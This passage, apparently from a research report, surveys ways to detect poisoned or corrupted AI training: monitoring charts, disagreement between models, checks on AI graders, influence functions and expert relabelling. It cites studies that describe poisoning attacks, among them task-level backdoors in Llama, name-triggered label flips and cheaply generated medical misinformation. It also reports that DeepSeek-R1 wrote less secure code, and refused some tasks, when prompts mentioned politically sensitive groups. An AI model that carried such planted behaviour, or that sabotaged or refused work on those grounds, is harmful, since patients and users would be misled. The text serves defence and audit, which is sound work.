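FAMOS also ran risk-adjusted CUSUM charts on the AI tools' outputs to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a tool would report each finding. The charts adjusted for age and sex, and each had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. They signalled changes for four findings, including an excess of reported masses in the middle of the chest. These results cover only the first site, because the platform deleted the second site's raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it.

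The four signals are hard to interpret because Luis and colleagues didn't correct for running many charts, and about one in 20 charts would signal by chance. Neither vendor updated its tool during the study, so any real change more likely came from the X-rays than from the models.

FAMOS therefore tested the monitoring of readers and outputs, but not whether the charts would react to a tampered model. At the second site, disagreement fell by about 12 percentage points in three months while the AI tools stayed the same. An expert audit could have missed a defect that raised disagreement by the same amount over those months, because the two changes would have cancelled out and the chart would have looked flat.

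### MEDLEY: using disagreement between models

The pneumonia defence that Abtahi and colleagues proposed in January 2026 applies a broader framework called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). MEDLEY runs several different models on the same case and keeps their conflicting answers for clinicians to review, instead of combining them into one answer. For a language model that advises on treatment, the comparison might include GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and specialised medical models. For a model bought from a vendor, it would include other vendors' models.

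A hospital would first record how often its models disagree in normal use, then look for departures from that pattern. Abtahi and colleagues propose three signatures of poisoning. Disagreement might rise suddenly for one demographic group, such as children. It might cluster in time in a way that gradual change would not explain. Or it might concentrate around one particular decision, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, instead of spreading across difficult cases. They hope that teaching clinicians to recognise these patterns will spare clinicians from investigating every dispute.

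A new scanner in a children's ward or a new guideline could produce the same patterns, so they are better treated as reasons to investigate than as proof of an attack.

Abtahi and colleagues also suggest how to interpret disagreement across vendors and over time. If one vendor's model differs from the rest, it may be compromised. If diverse current models agree but differ from older versions, medicine has probably changed. The second rule could fail badly if several vendors trained their latest models on the same poisoned web pages, because auditors would mistake the shared defect for medical progress.

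There could also be many alerts. Three sound models that each make independent errors on 5% of yes-or-no cases would disagree on about 14% of them. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that radiologists disagree on only 3–5% of cases even in expert panels, but studies of medical experts on other tasks have found rates several times higher.

The researchers who proposed monitoring disagreement over time and across groups call the idea unvalidated and list its computing cost, number of alerts and false alarm rate as open questions. *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) describes a working demonstration in which more than 30 language models suggested diagnoses for synthetic cases. The software sorted each diagnosis by the share of models that proposed it and kept even those with less than 10% support, some of which were rare or regional diseases. The demonstration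 showed that software can organise disagreement on this scale, but it did not include a deliberately poisoned model.

### Recording overrides and checking AI graders

Experts who use AI at work already register disagreement whenever they override its advice. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording these cases in a standard form with eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its stated reasons, the risk level, two scores for how well the answer fits policy and evidence, whether the expert overrode it, and what the expert chose instead. An institution could then compare override rates across types of task. The experts' replacement answers may be more useful than the rates, because they would show, for instance, that an AI keeps recommending one drug where experts choose another.

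*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of monitoring "systemic oversight" and distinguishes it from correcting individual outputs as they appear.

Override rates need careful interpretation, however. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, and argues that these overrides are a rich source of information about what experts prefer. But clinicians may also dismiss alerts that are correct but unhelpful. And where the normal rate is 96%, it can rise by only four percentage points, which leaves little room for a chart to show that the system has got worse.

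Tempest-Walters's proposed design could also hide corruption. An AI grader supplies the policy and evidence scores, and the system invites the expert to override an answer only if at least one score is medium or low. If the grader has the same defect as the model, it may give wrong answers high scores, and those answers would be recorded as accepted unless the expert objected at the final sign-off. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that seeing a low score may itself prompt an override, and that experts look harder at high-risk cases.

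The paper's only trial used 19 published rheumatology cases. The AI grader gave fairly consistent scores when it marked the same answers twice, but no experts used the system, and the overrides came from the published record.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) proposes monitoring the graders themselves. Clinicians would check a random sample of graded outputs, and a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart would track how often they disagreed with the grader. In the paper's example, an AI tool that writes up medical visits starts leaving out follow-up instructions. The grader's scores stay steady because its criteria don't cover such instructions, but clinicians notice the omissions and disagree with the grader more often.

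A rise in disagreement could also come from a change in the grader or in the cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing tools in which changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They therefore recommend that the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. Because those cases never change, a shift in the scores must come from the grader.

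In Li's test of this idea, the fixed cases revealed a switch from one Gemini model to another as grader in all 60 runs. In a harder test, a stricter instruction lowered the grader's scores enough to make the product look worse. The method correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs, provided it waited for up to 300 more items after the first alarm. The grader has to re-score the fixed cases often enough, or the evidence that the grader changed will arrive too long after the false alarm about the product.

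Fixed cases cannot show whether a grader still works on new kinds of patients, so Abou Mrad and colleagues propose combining them with clinicians' reviews of recent cases. Clinicians would also review a random sample of the cases where clinician and grader agreed, in case both had made the same mistake. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal.

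## Tracing a pattern of disagreement to the training data

Suppose a monitoring chart raises an alarm for a chest X-ray model, and most of the disputed X-rays are of children. To find out whether the model's training is the cause, auditors can adjudicate the disputed cases, group the confirmed errors, rule out other causes, compare the model with other models, and then search the training data. The early steps take little effort, and auditors often need to go no further. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but the full sequence is a proposal.

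### From disputed cases to a pattern of errors

The auditors first have other radiologists adjudicate the disagreements, because experts' mistakes can form a pattern too. If these radiologists side with the model on most of the children's X-rays, the problem is with the reviewers, who may rarely see children. If they side with the reviewers, the auditors have a set of confirmed model errors to explain.

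The auditors then sort those errors by patient group, topic, hospital and date. They should compare error rates rather than counts, since children may dominate the list only because the auditors sampled more of them. They should also check the direction of the errors. If someone changed the pneumonia labels on children's X-rays to "no finding", a model trained on them should miss pneumonia in children but seldom report it falsely. A model that is bad at reading small chests would probably make both mistakes. MEDLEY proposes groupings of this kind as signs of poisoning, such as errors concentrated on one decision. In written answers, the equivalent is a wrong drug or an odd phrase that recurs.

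### Other causes to rule out

Several ordinary causes can also produce a cluster of confirmed errors.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that favours corruption |
|---|---|---|
| A changed guideline | Mark the answers by the guideline that applied when developers collected the training data | The answers are wrong by the old guideline too |
| Changed inputs, such as a new scanner or new kinds of patients | Run stored cases from before the change through the model | The model makes the same errors on the old cases |
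| Changed software around the model | Run the model alone, without web search, filters or added instructions | The errors remain |
| Ordinary weakness | Compare the model's results on other cases that are as hard and as rare in the training data | The model does well on those cases |

A model that recommends last year's dose is out of date. One that recommends a dose no guideline ever contained needs a different explanation.

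Changes in the software around a model can look much like corrupted training. In its audit *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year the chatbots gained live web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. In 2024 they had repeated the false claim in about 26% of the questions they did answer, so answering every question at that error rate would have raised the overall figure from 18% to 26%, nearly half of the increase. NewsGuard blames web search for leading chatbots to unreliable pages. Neither change requires corrupted training.

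Ordinary weakness is the hardest cause to exclude, because a model can be bad at something for many reasons. Suppose X-rays of patients over 80 are as rare in the training data as X-rays of children, and radiologists find both equally hard to read. If the model reads the older patients' X-rays well, rarity and difficulty probably don't explain why it fails on the children's.

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, one alarm raised the chance of corruption to about 20%. A result four times as likely under corruption as under the other explanations would then raise it to 50%. One-directional errors and high-confidence errors may be two signs of the same fact, so auditors shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

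### Comparing the model with other models

The auditors next give the same cases to earlier versions of the model and to models from other developers. If version 3 read the children's X-rays correctly and version 4 does not, the auditors can focus on the data and rewards that changed between the two versions. If a model trained on separate data also reads the X-rays correctly, the cases are not simply too hard. If every model fails, the cases may be difficult, or the models may share a source of error, such as web pages they were all trained on.

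*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) tested an automatic version of this comparison for detecting task-level poisoning, in which an attacker makes a model insert chosen content whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing verse. The task sets off the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to find. The auditor can query the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, but cannot see the training data.

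In the first stage, the auditor gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their predictions of the next piece of text differ. In the second, the auditor takes the three tasks with the largest average difference, collects 90 responses per task from each model, and searches for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

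The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned each one on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the target task. The method identified the target task for 45 of those 53, and for 56 of all 108. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because clean fine-tuning had led that model to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries.

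The comparison with the base model prevented most false alarms. Without it, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models when given the task to examine, but it also flagged at least one task in 28 of the 30 clean models. Narrowing the search first was just as important. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 poisoned ones.

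Expert review might do this narrowing better than the first stage. In a smaller test on 12 poisoned models, the researchers spread the clean training examples over 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. The full method named the right task for at most two models, down from eight, because ordinary fine-tuning had changed so many other tasks. The second stage still detected every successful attack when the researchers supplied the target task. Experts could also point to a task missing from the auditors' list. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

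However, the second stage looks only for repeated wording. It missed two models that put "Birds" into nearly every verse, because the base model also wrote verses about birds. It would probably also miss a model that recommended wrong doses in different words each time. The comparison also depends on the base model being sound, so it can't reveal a defect that existed before fine-tuning.

### Contrast pairs

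Once the auditors suspect that a particular feature causes the errors, they can test it with contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in one feature that should make no difference. For example, an auditor might give a language model the same patient's history twice, changing only the name of the hospital. If the recommended dose changes consistently over many pairs, the name is affecting the model's recommendation. Experts have to choose the feature, because one that looks irrelevant to an outsider, such as the patient's age, may be a good reason to change the dose. The auditors also need to run each input several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

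CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports a large test of this kind. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the model's instructions about who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, making 30,250 requests per model. An AI grader scored how vulnerable each piece of code was to attack. A person scored 85 of the responses by the same rules, and compared with those scores, the grader was 91% accurate in identifying vulnerable code.

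CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions contained no politically sensitive phrase, and in 27.2% when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a detailed answer, whereas Western models almost always wrote it.

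The Tibet comparison is weaker than it looks because it changes the purpose of the code as well as the place. A proper contrast pair would compare an industrial control system in Tibet with one elsewhere. Each variation also received only 250 responses. If both percentages come from samples of that size, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so we would expect three or four such gaps among 120 variations. Similar results for several politically sensitive subjects are better evidence than the 27.2% figure alone.

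The researchers ran the model's published weights directly, so the filters in DeepSeek's app can't be the cause. The behaviour must come from the model itself, presumably from its training, but the tests can't show which part of the training produced it. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the results and offers only a possible explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. That training could have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then spread to unrelated work such as programming. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code deliberately. Another possibility, which CrowdStrike doesn't discuss, is that the training data contained little good code alongside mentions of these subjects.

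CrowdStrike found the same bias, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. The smaller model could have learned the bias from R1, so this result is not independent confirmation. Auditors who want an independent comparison should check whether one model was trained on another's outputs, even if the two have different designs.

### Finding suspect training examples

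Auditors with access to the training data can look for the examples behind a confirmed error. The exact way to measure one example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

Δf ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the wrong answer, and Δf is the estimated change in f if the developers had left out z, one of the n training examples. L(z) is the model's loss on z, which measures how badly the model fits that example. The gradients ∇f and ∇L(z) describe how f and L(z) change with small changes in each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H and dividing by n gives the estimated shift in the parameters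 from leaving out z, and multiplying that shift by ∇f gives its effect on the output.

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter learns the dose of a drug by averaging five training examples, four giving 10 mg and one wrongly giving 60 mg. Its answer is 20 mg. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for each example is the model's answer minus the example's dose. The formula estimates that leaving out the 60 mg example would change the answer by (20 − 60)/5, or −8 mg, while leaving out any of the others would change it by +2 mg, so the wrong example stands out. But retraining without it gives 10 mg, not the predicted 12 mg, so the estimate is better for ranking suspect examples than for predicting the exact effect of removing them.

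*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Jiawei Li, 2026) used these estimates to look for poisoned examples in fine-tuning data. In 1,000 of 50,000 examples, the attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" and changed the label to positive. The model's overall accuracy was 56.52% with or without the poison. Li's method compares each training example's influence on ordinary test sentences with its influence on versions with the opposite meaning. A normal example's influence should reverse too, but a poisoned example's should stay strong and unchanged because the model has tied the label to the name rather than the meaning.

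The method was almost useless with one way of reversing the sentences. In a test on 1,000 examples, 3.3% of them poisoned, it found every poisoned example, but it must have flagged more than 900 examples in total, because only 3.5% of those it flagged were poisoned. Flagging only examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of rewording raised that share to 100% and still found 91% of the poisoned examples. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 95.0% for this version, but the other two figures imply 99.7%.) Even with small models, scoring 1,000 examples with six rewordings took up to four hours on one powerful chip. For a large model, auditors would need to narrow the search first, perhaps to data on the topic where experts confirmed the errors.

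Confident learning is a simpler method for data with fixed labels, and it flags labels to which a model gives a low probability. The auditors split the data into parts. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and use it to predict the labels in that part, so every prediction comes from a model that did not train on the example. For each label, they then average its predicted probability across the examples that carry it. Suppose this average is 70% for pneumonia. If the model gives an X-ray labelled "no finding" an 85% chance of pneumonia, which is above the average, the X-ray's label is suspect.

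This works well for scattered mistakes, because the many correct labels teach the model what the few wrong ones should have been. Like uncertainty-led sampling, it could miss labels that someone had changed consistently, such as every pneumonia label for patients under 20. Auditors would need experts, or a model trained on other data, to find those.

### Relabelling by experts

Expert time is usually too scarce for checking every label, so auditors have to decide which ones to check first. An influential early answer came from Microsoft researchers, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. They gave each example a priority score:

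Priority = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy is high when the model assigns the existing label a low probability. The entropy is high when the model spreads its probability across several labels, which suggests a case that several experts would have to discuss. Subtracting the entropy from the cross-entropy ranks obvious mistakes ahead of difficult cases. Suppose an X-ray is labelled clear. If the model gives a 95% chance of pneumonia, the score is 3.00 − 0.20, or 2.80. At 60%, it is 0.92 − 0.67, or 0.25. Experts then review the examples, starting with the highest score, and keep adding labels to each one until one label has a majority. The auditors can update the model with the corrected labels as they go.

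Bernhardt and colleagues tested the procedure by simulation, on everyday photographs and on about 26,600 chest X-rays with 12.7% of their labels wrong. The computer drew each new label from the answers that people had already given for that image, rather than from newly recruited experts, so the simulated reviewers disagreed and made mistakes as real ones would. The procedure corrected labels up to four times as effectively as choosing images at random.

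They also tested whether cleaner labels improved the model. On a set of 5,000 photographs with 30% of the labels wrong, a standard classifier was 64.1% accurate. Relabelling about a third of the images raised the accuracy to between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on which model chose the images. A classifier trained on entirely correct labels was 73.6% accurate.

Wrong labels can also make the worse of two models appear better. In one example with 40% of the labels wrong, the first classifier scored 46.5% and the second 45.9%, but on correct labels the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%. Auditors should therefore have experts clean the test labels before using them to judge whether an old or new version is at fault.

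The savings apply to errors that the model can recognise. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a model trained on wrong labels can learn their biases and then fail to flag the wrong labels, or flag correct ones instead. Auditors can therefore use the disputed cases, rather than the model's ranking, to decide which labels to check first. If experts have confirmed that a model misses pneumonia in children, for example, the auditors can start by having them relabel children's X-rays.

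### Checking where the data came from

A provenance check traces each example to its source and to the people or software that changed it. If most of the wrong labels on children's images came from a single account in one week, tampering or a faulty tool becomes much more likely than a mistake common among radiologists. File histories and access records can help distinguish tampering from a faulty tool.

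A language model's developer may keep its training records private, so outsiders have to rely on traces of the training data. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as a source of training text. The group found at least 17 copies from 2023 of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. When the researchers gave the article's opening to Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But another Russian propaganda site had nearly 10,000 archived pages, and the same test produced none of its text. A page's presence in a public archive is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from it.

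*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete public example of tracing a pattern of outputs to training data. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. That difference alone could reflect Chinese-language writing in general, but the researchers also searched a public training dataset for text that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

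The researchers then gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly. This suggests that the models had seen the phrases in training. Waight and colleagues say that no single piece of evidence is conclusive. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, so it would count as corrupted training but not as a deliberate attack.

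Auditors can automate some provenance checks. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, planted altered datasets where AI research agents could find them. In the first 450 trials, the agents reported the false finding without any warning in about half and noticed the manipulation in 6%. The researchers then instructed the agents to check each dataset's citations, reputation, statistics and consistency with related datasets, and to consider that someone might have poisoned it. With these instructions, the agents never reported the false finding without a warning, and they detected the manipulation in 77% of trials. Conflicts with related datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values, best predicted a high-risk verdict. The agents retrieved these datasets for analysis, not training, but the same two checks would be easy to run on a batch of training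 examples.

### Removing the suspect data and retraining

All of these methods identify training examples that may have caused the errors. The strongest test is to remove those examples, or correct their labels, and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. If experts find that the errors have gone, the examples probably caused them. Since any retraining can change a model's answers, the auditors should also train a comparison model with an equally large random selection of similar data removed instead. Training each model several times from different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance. Experts should judge the outputs without knowing which model produced them.

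Li ran a basic version of this test. Removing the 1–3% of examples the method had flagged made the models behave almost like models trained on clean data.

If the errors persist, the data may still be the cause, because the auditors may not have removed enough of it. An auditor who removed 90% of 5,000 poisoned documents would leave 500 behind, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed to create a simple backdoor. Auditors should also retrain from a version of the model that was not yet trained on the suspect data, because further training may not erase what the model has already learned.

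Retraining the largest language models is too expensive for most audits. A cheaper alternative is to train a smaller, clean model further on the suspect data and see whether the same errors appear. Waight and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese text. They trained copies on news scripted by the Chinese state, on other state-controlled news from similar dates and on similar topics, or on general Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but the scripted news had the strongest. The experiment shows that scripted news can cause this pattern, although a commercial model trained on a different mixture of text may have acquired it in another way.

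Auditors who have no training data can try to remove the suspected behaviour from the model directly. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) train a small add-on to an image classifier for each possible answer and look for an answer that the model adopts unusually easily, which may mean a backdoor already leads to it. Two versions of the test agreed on an answer for about 70% of 89 classifiers with backdoors, and in 98% of those cases it was the answer the attacker had chosen. The researchers then use another add-on to remove the backdoor. A successful repair is evidence that the diagnosis was right, but it can't identify the training examples or the person responsible.

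Some defects can't be fixed by removing a small set of bad examples. If a flawed reward caused the errors, the auditors would have to change the reward and repeat that stage of training. A hidden objective could be even harder to trace, and audits for hidden objectives also use other methods.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

A dispute about Russian propaganda shows how hard it is to attribute false answers to corrupted training without these tests. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so several research groups suspect it is aimed at AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

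NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. NewsGuard presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked directly to false stories on the network's sites.

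These figures show that the chatbots repeated the claims, but not where they got them. About 151 answers were false, and at least 95 of those had no direct link to a Pravda story. Two of the chatbots never cited sources. The chatbots could also have read the claims elsewhere, because the network copies its material from Russian state media and other outlets. NewsGuard also describes two ways the claims can reach a chatbot. They can be in the text used to train it, which would be corrupted training, or in pages it retrieves when it answers, which would not.

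Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used the site to support the claim. All 34 were responses to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones written to match specific Pravda stories, rather than to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

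Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations probably reflect data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented or copied it. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers as misinformation even though they warned the reader. NewsGuard's scoring rules do count an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim and only urges caution. Differences in questions, chatbots and scoring could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

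Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that ordinary users would seldom meet these claims, but their evidence against grooming is weaker. They expected successful grooming to produce citations across all kinds of questions. Yet planted text should have the most effect where little other text competes with it, so grooming and data voids both predict false answers to narrow questions. Training data can have the same gaps as search results. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A propagandist can also create or exploit a data void. The study was also small, as its authors stress, since the 416 answers came from repeating 13 questions.

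Later evidence mainly suggests that the citations themselves came from retrieval. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. A chatbot that finds its sources through web search could easily switch in this way.

It is still unclear whether the network has also changed what models learn in training. DFRLab found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It could not test whether a model had learned them, because the large open model it used had a training cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Models could plausibly be influenced this way, since Graf and colleagues found that comments planted on ordinary websites could pass developers'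 filters and influence small models, even when the text did not imitate a chat.

Running the same chatbots with web search switched off would help separate the influence of training data from that of search results, and comparing versions trained before and after the pages appeared would narrow the cause further. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites from its data before training. A developer could test the pages' effect directly by training two small models, one with those pages and one without, and having fact-checkers compare their answers.

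## How often experts catch defects that are known to be there

An expert audit can work only if experts reject a substantial share of the wrong answers they see. The earlier sample-size examples used a catch rate of 44%, which comes from a test with planted errors. In such a test, the researchers know which outputs are wrong but the reviewers don't, so the researchers can count the errors the reviewers missed. Few such tests exist, and each covers only part of the method.

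### Planted errors in an AI grader's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied an AI grader that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, scored 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They first rated ten qualities of each video, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5 without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round they saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

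If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of 26 altered scores. They also objected to 10% of 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the reference answer. A researcher set the reference answer after reading the AI's comments, which could have biased it in the AI's favour. However, four other ways of setting it gave almost the same separation between altered and correct scores.

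Experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If a defect affects 0.5% of cases, experts who catch it 44% of the time need 1,361 reviews for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At a catch rate of 29%, they need about 2,065. Experts also caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

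The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was altered and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert who scored a video correctly in the first round should keep that score when the AI gives a wrong one, so a low revision rate is partly desirable. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards a false score. Agreement ratings are more useful for an audit because they averaged 2.73 for altered scores and 3.85 for correct ones, while revision rates hardly differed. Auditors should therefore ask experts directly whether an output is wrong, rather than infer it from whether the experts changed their own scores.

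It is unclear how well the 44% carries over to an audit for corrupted training. The researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores individually by hand, so the errors had no common cause that an expert might have noticed. People who see errors that often may also stay more alert than people looking for a rare defect. The researchers dropped eight of the 34 from the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. That knowledge is the main reason to use a domain expert, so the test left out the errors that would matter most in an audit.

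A mistake that nobody had planted suggests that reviewers can miss errors when they lack that knowledge. The narration of a biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI grader flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it. Every expert scored videos in all four subjects, so most were presumably working outside their own field for much of the study.

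### What these rates would mean for an audit

Suppose 4% of a model's outputs are wrong, and experts in an audit reject 44% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Among 1,000 outputs, they would reject about 18 of the 40 wrong ones and 96 of the 960 right ones, so fewer than one in six rejections would be correct.

A deterioration in the model would also be hard to see. With a model error rate of m, the experts' rejection rate would be:

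0.44m + 0.10(1 − m) = 0.10 + 0.34m

If the model's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the rejection rate would rise only from 11.7% to 13.4%. Auditors would need about 2,300 reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise in a single test at the 5% significance level, even if they knew the normal rejection rate exactly. If the experts made no mistakes, auditors would need about 150.

Adjudication recovers much of the difference. If other experts check every rejection and correctly discard the false alarms, the rate of confirmed errors rises from 2.2% to 4.4%, and about 350 reviews are enough to detect the change. The adjudicators would need to check only 40 to 50 of these. The experts would still miss more than half of the wrong outputs, but missed errors matter less for detecting a change than false alarms do.

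Using several experts per case involves a similar choice. Suppose three experts judge each output and make independent errors at the *EduPanel* rates. If one objection is enough to reject an output, they catch 82% of wrong outputs but also reject 27% of right ones. If at least two must object, false alarms fall to about 3%, but the catch rate falls to 41%, slightly lower than for one expert alone. An audit with good adjudicators could use the first rule to collect cases for them to review, while an audit without adjudicators would do better with the second rule. Experts' errors are not always independent, however, and in the DNA example a dozen reviewers caught no more than one would have.

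### Poisoned texts among medical texts

Experts can also look for corruption in the documents that an AI system searches before it answers. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies attackers who plant false documents there. In a small test, two PhD candidates in medicine searched 200 texts for poisoned ones. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned texts they found with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned. Their average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were poisoned and 0.09 when only two were.

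The paper takes this as evidence that the texts are hard to spot, especially when they are rare. But F1 falls as poisoned texts become rarer even if the reviewers are just as good at recognising them, because the same false-alarm rate produces more false alarms for each real find. A reviewer who caught 81% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones would score 0.49 in the first pool and 0.09 in the second. The scores are therefore compatible with quite a high catch rate, although other combinations fit too and two reviewers are too few to settle the matter. In a large training set, even reviewers with that catch rate and false-alarm rate would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

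### Models trained on medical misinformation

In both of those tests, the reviewers judged material that someone had altered directly. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, corrupted the training data and then had people read what the models wrote. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a large public collection of training text, with false medical articles. The main experiment covered 60 topics, split equally among general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

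GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, generated the false articles. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reproduces one of the prompts, an instruction to write a realistic research paper whose advice would harm a patient, and to be subtle. The researchers then trained clean and poisoned models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters and had them continue short openings, such as a drug's name followed by "risks" or "treatment". Reviewers read hundreds of these passages and judged whether they were harmful. The supplement does not record whether the reviewers knew which model had written each passage. If they did know, they might have judged the poisoned models more harshly.

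At the lowest dose, vaccine misinformation replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads. According to a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, this amounted to 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 4.8% is presumably in percentage points, because a review of hundreds of passages could not have detected a relative increase that small. Carew's summary for physicians gives a P value of 0.038, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the misinformation had no effect.

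The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, such as MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. At this dose, human reviewers rejected a higher share of the poisoned models' outputs, a difference the benchmarks did not show. This is the best available support for the idea behind an expert audit, because the defect came from training.

The comparison doesn't give a catch rate, however. The reviewers' verdicts determined which passages counted as harmful, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmful passages they missed. The researchers also knew which topics to ask about and had a clean model trained in the same way for comparison, advantages that auditors would usually lack. Auditors could use an earlier version of the model instead, but the two versions would also differ in many harmless ways.

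Even with those advantages, reviewers would have to read many passages to detect such a small effect. Suppose they judged 20% of a clean model's passages harmful and 24.8% of a poisoned model's. They would have to read about 930 passages from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

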